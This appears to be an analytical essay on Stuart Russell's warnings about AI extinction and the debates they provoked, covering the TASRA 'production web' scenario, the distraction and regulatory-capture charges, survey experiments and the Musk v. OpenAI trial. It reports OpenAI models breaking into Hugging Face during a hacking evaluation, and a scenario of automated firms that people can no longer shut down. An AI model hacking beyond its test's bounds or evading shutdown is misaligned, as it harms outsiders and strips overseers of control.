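Even if all five premises are true, they do not explain how everyone would die. Andrew Ng (2023) made this objection in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers a week after the extinction statement. He accepted that AI brings bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentration of power, but he wrote, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." He respected Bengio and Hinton, who had signed the statement, and said he would talk to people who might explain it.

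Later that month Critch and Russell published *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI. Critch (2023), announcing the paper, described it as partly a response to calls for more detailed accounts, including a recent exchange between Ng and Bengio. *TASRA* sorts the harms into six types by who is accountable. The types depend on whether a single group created the technology, and whether that group expected a large effect on society, foresaw the danger, meant to do harm, and was acting for a state.

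| Type of harm | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators, none of them mainly accountable | Trading algorithms from different firms interact and crash the stock market |
| Bigger than expected | The creators did not foresee a large effect | A popular advice chatbot leads groups of friends to quit their jobs |
| Worse than expected | The creators wanted a large effect and expected it to be good | An email assistant gradually makes its users distrust each other |
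| Wilful indifference | The creators accept the harm as a side effect of profit or influence | A company ignores staff who warn that its product creates problems for users |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals intend the harm | Someone loads delivery drones with explosives |
| State weaponisation | States intend the harm | Drones carry out mass killings in a war |

Most of these examples fall far short of extinction. The fullest answer to Ng is a story of the first type, which Critch and Russell call the "production web". It begins with software that helps managers and soon replaces them. Fully automated companies work faster and more cheaply, so companies that keep human staff fail. The automated companies prefer to trade with each other, until those in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing can supply all each other's needs without human involvement. For years people benefit from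 cheap goods. But the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size and market share learned from human executives, and no auditor can work out what they are doing. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then people depend on them for basic needs and can't agree on when or how to shut them down. In the best case people manage to shut them down, but face decades of hardship and possibly famine as a result. In the worst case humanity fights the companies, or dies out before it can organise a defence.

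In this story, people hand power to machines, rather than machines seizing it, because each company that refuses goes out of business. The story therefore doesn't rely on much of the argument Russell made to the Senate. Critch and Russell say that research on a single misaligned system, including Russell's own framing in *Human Compatible*, is not enough.

The least convincing part of the story is that people become unable to stop the companies. Governments control land, power grids and armies, and all of them would have to fail for a long time, even as the air became harder to breathe. Critch and Russell anticipate this objection by pointing out that people built the fossil fuel industry and still find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate. That comparison makes a long delay believable, but it is weaker evidence that governments would keep failing when everyone's survival was visibly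 at stake.

So Ng got an account of how AI could cause human extinction, but no estimate of how likely that is. *TASRA* was not really designed to provide one. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that *TASRA*'s categories do not explicitly cover the killing of all humans.

### From GPT-4 to the "loss-of-control transition"

Russell has become more pessimistic since spring 2023. At that time he was not much worried about GPT-4 going rogue, because he thought language models were bad at planning far ahead, though he added that many people were trying to fix this. His Senate statements already show some change. In July 2023 he wrote that general-purpose AI would present "potential catastrophic risks" given how little anyone knew about controlling it. In December he repeated the sentence without the word "potential".

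By July 2026 Russell was talking about a "loss-of-control transition", when an AI system is capable enough to achieve its objectives, whatever they are, so that "we no longer have a say in what happens". He spoke of what happens "before that loss-of-control transition", which suggests that he still places it in the future. Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, who quotes these words, nevertheless wrote that in Russell's view AI had already crossed this threshold.

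Gardels connected Russell's warning with OpenAI's statement that month that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, as reported in The Irish Times's *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The incident is good evidence for part of Russell's argument. Models can now do serious damage to outsiders in pursuit of a task, and the limits on planning that reassured him in 2023 no longer offer much protection. The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction, because hacking is less surprising in a hacking test than it would be from an office assistant, and breaking into one company is far less than taking control away from everyone.

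Russell put more weight on an earlier transition, which he said is much harder to notice. It comes when the time left before people lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to solve the control problem. He said most of the people he talks to think this has already happened. Nobody can measure either period, so this is only an informed opinion. Even if they are right, governments could lengthen the time left by slowing the companies down.

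## Whether the warnings distracted from present harms or served the industry

Other critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement were more concerned with how Russell's argument affected public debate than with whether it was sound. They made three charges, which commentators often treat as one.

The distraction charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. If so, public concern, lawmakers' time or research money for those harms should have fallen as extinction became a popular subject. The marketing charge is that warnings about an all-powerful technology advertise it. Evidence for that would be investors or customers who came because of the warnings, or company documents that planned for this. The last charge is regulatory capture, in which companies turn the regulation meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Critics would need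 to show that companies backed rules newcomers cannot afford to follow while resisting rules that are costly to themselves.

All three charges could be true even if the danger is real. Locksmiths profit from fear of burglars, and burglars exist.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The pause letter's footnotes cite "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the biases and environmental impact of language models. On 31 March 2023 the four published a hostile reply through DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the harms they identified as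 the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

Ethicists who criticised the pause letter blamed its priorities on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. According to *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (2023), they wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and be accountable for their products' output. They also denied that the race towards larger models was inevitable, calling it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". The letter's supporters similarly thought companies could choose to stop.

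In the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, responded that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, had argued that the AI of the time could already affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, so a catastrophe would not require human-level machines.

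The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most specific argument that the letter distracted from present harms, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were the right subjects, but thought the letter focused on the wrong danger in each.

| Subject | Danger in the pause letter | Harm Narayanan and Kapoor considered more pressing |
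|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Machines flood the internet with propaganda | People rely on wrong answers; CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool |
| Work | Machines take all the jobs | Companies use artists' work without paying, and workers filter toxic content for under $2 an hour |
| Safety | Nonhuman minds escape human control | Hackers make AI assistants leak personal data or shut down other systems |

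They were right that a pause would do nothing about models already on the market. They also wrote that long-term worries had "diverted resources" from pressing risks, but gave no figures. They argued too that the letter flattered the companies by exaggerating what the models could do. That was a fair criticism when applied to GPT-4, but it is much weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into another company during a test. That incident also blurs the distinction in the last row of the table, since it was both an ordinary security failure and a case of models going where their developers did not intend.

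### Russell's own answer

Russell's Senate testimony in July 2023 is his best reply to the charge of distraction. He discussed bias, manipulation, disinformation and job losses before general-purpose AI, and the first group of measures he proposed was "urgent regulation to address current problems".

Russell said the algorithms that choose what people see on social media have more power over what humans take in than any dictator in history. He counted more than 300 automated "news" websites filled with largely fake or empty articles. He described ChatGPT falsely reporting that a law professor had been found guilty of sexual harassment and that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes. He wanted researchers to have access to the platforms' data, and people to have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine. He also asked for enforceable labels on machine-made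 content and more precise legal definitions of fairness.

Much of this matches what Gebru and her coauthors wanted, including labelling and making companies responsible for showing that their products are safe to use. Russell said little about the low-paid workers and uncompensated artists who were among his critics' main concerns, but it would be unfair to accuse him of ignoring present harms. The extinction statement is harder to defend against that charge, because its 22 words mention no present harms and far more people read it than his testimony.

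Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, responded to the concern about distraction from present harms when the extinction statement came out. He said that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to think only of them. This was Hendrycks's argument, not Russell's, although Russell's testimony did address both present harms and future risks. Evidence is needed to establish whether institutions do the same.

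### What survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

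Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how serious they would be. In the first and third experiments, reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

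In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found an increase of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably due to chance, though a small effect on some people remains possible.

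These are good experiments, but they measure the effect of five headlines, not of years of news coverage. They also don't test how people choose when time or money is limited. A participant can rate both kinds of danger ten out of ten, but a senator with time for one hearing has to choose its subject, and a funder cannot give the same money to two laboratories. Lawmakers could therefore neglect biased software even if the public worried about it as much as ever.

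There is little evidence about how the warnings affected institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, treats the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. Existential risk did reach the top of government in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* mentions discussions in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the UK held its AI Safety Summit that November. But the critics also need evidence that present harms lost attention. The EU's AI Act is some evidence against their claim. Russell told senators that a large fraction of the draft's clauses dealt with bias, and legislators added rules for the most powerful models without dropping that part of the law.

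The warnings were also not very good at capturing the public's attention, if that was their aim. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people.

### Whether the warnings were advertising

As soon as the extinction statement appeared, journalists raised the charge that such warnings served as marketing. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* likened it to "a reverse marketing campaign", and the Los Angeles Times's *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited a March column in which Brian Merchant argued that apocalyptic talk served Altman's marketing strategy. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an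 editorial published a few weeks later, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment.

The 2023 warnings came too late to explain the $20 billion that Hogarth counted, which investors had put in by the end of March 2023. The public heard of the pause letter only two days before the end of that month, and the extinction statement came two months later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the interest and investment, which then led people to worry about where the technology was going. A product that could change the world, even dangerously, might attract investors, so warnings from earlier years may have helped to bring in money, but nobody has shown how much.

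The charge that the warnings were marketing also fits some signers much better than others. Altman's company sold AI, but Russell and Bengio were professors, and Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers.

The science writer Philip Ball made a more careful version of the charge in October 2026, after a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned of extinction. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. He does not think its leaders are simply lying, since they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He is right that knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on how societies collapse or survive. He is less convincing when he treats extinction as a story the industry imposed, since Turing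 warned of machines taking control in 1951, and Russell published his article with Hawking in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

### Whether the companies wanted the rules

The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected that the campaign was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times noted that social media companies had similarly asked for rules and then been included in the discussions when legislators wrote them. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* pointed out that Altman signed the extinction statement shortly after suggesting that EU regulation might force OpenAI out of Europe. He had retracted the remark a few days before signing, but it is still the best evidence from that month for the charge that the warnings served the industry.

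*Nature*'s editors, however, thought that talk of doomsday weakens the case for regulating the industry, while critics who suspect regulatory capture think the companies use such talk to get regulation. Both can be right only if the companies want rules for hypothetical future systems but resist rules for the products they sell now. Altman's remark fits this, because the EU proposals dealt with matters such as privacy, copyright and police use of AI.

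Russell's proposals look unlike anything an established company would request. His red lines would have kept OpenAI's models off the market. He also wanted to license developers, and told senators this need not be onerous, because a restaurant needs about ten permits to open and 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year. Some of his rules could still help the largest companies if they could comply. He cited the spread of open-source models as a reason to act quickly, because it would make enforcement harder. His recall rule would be hardest on developers who cannot call back the copies they have given away, and these developers are among the main competitors of companies that sell access to closed models. The capture charge is therefore somewhat persuasive as a warning about the effects of his rules, but there is no evidence that he intended to help the industry.

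Russell said in New Delhi in 2026 that company heads want to stop but that none can do so alone. This answers the accusation of hypocrisy, since it explains how someone can sincerely fear a technology and go on building it, but it does not answer the accusation of regulatory capture. An executive trapped in a race has at least as much reason as a cynical one to want rules that slow down competitors. A better test is whether executives make sacrifices themselves, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Amodei has called for a slowdown that would include his own company, but neither has submitted to a regulator with the power to refuse a release. Russell's remedy does not depend on the executives' sincerity, because governments would enforce it.

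### Musk's conflict of interest

The suspicion of self-interest was strongest in Musk's case. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018. His foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer. In March 2023, about three weeks before the public heard of the pause letter, he registered the company X.AI in Nevada. He launched it as xAI in July.

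Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected at the time that the pause would stop OpenAI's progress while other companies caught up. The letter's wording supports him. The pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a new company could have spent the six months building a model as powerful as GPT-4 without breaking it. Tegmark told Reuters that the idea of Musk slowing down the competition was "quite hilarious" and that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. That is a good defence of the text and of signers such as Russell, who had no rival product, but it doesn't remove Musk's conflict of interest.

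Musk's position has not become easier to defend either. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Tortured AI Logic Stuns Critics* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he warned employees of the coding company Cursor that AI was uncontrollable, while urging SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, to catch up with its rivals.

### Russell as a witness in Musk v. OpenAI

In spring 2026, Russell was the only expert witness on AI itself hired by Musk's lawyers for a court case in Oakland, California. Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission to which he had given $38 million. OpenAI replied that the suit was meant to help Musk's own AI company, xAI.

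On 30 April, before Russell took the stand, OpenAI's lawyers asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to keep extinction out of his testimony. Musk's lawyer Steve Molo protested, "We all could die because of AI," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The judge accepted that there were risks but ruled that the trial was not about them. She also said that Musk was himself building a company "in the exact same space", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*.

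When Russell testified on 4 May, with the topic of extinction excluded, he spoke about many of the present harms that his critics had accused the letter's signers of neglecting. An Associated Press report in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) lists racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. He also described a "winner take all" race, in which the first company to develop general-purpose AI would gain a growing lead over everyone else. He said there was a tension between that pursuit and safety, an argument that applied to xAI as much as to OpenAI.

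OpenAI's lawyers established during cross-examination that Russell had not evaluated the company's corporate structure or its specific safety policies, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. That made his testimony of limited use to Musk, whose case depended on what OpenAI had promised and done. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) cited his signature on the pause letter as part of the background that made him credible on the dangers of the AI race.

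Reports of his fee differ. The Associated Press reported $5,000 an hour, while The Verge's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks* put it at $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that. Even at the lower rate, 40 hours would have earned him $160,000. The money is a poor explanation for his views, since he had told senators much the same three years earlier. But by accepting it, he lent his authority to one competitor in a race he wanted governments to stop. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) described OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt implying that Musk's fears about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge.

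On 18 May the nine advisory jurors found after about two hours that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted their finding the same day. The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They also did not rule on OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes as an accusation that Musk had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff to create a rival business.
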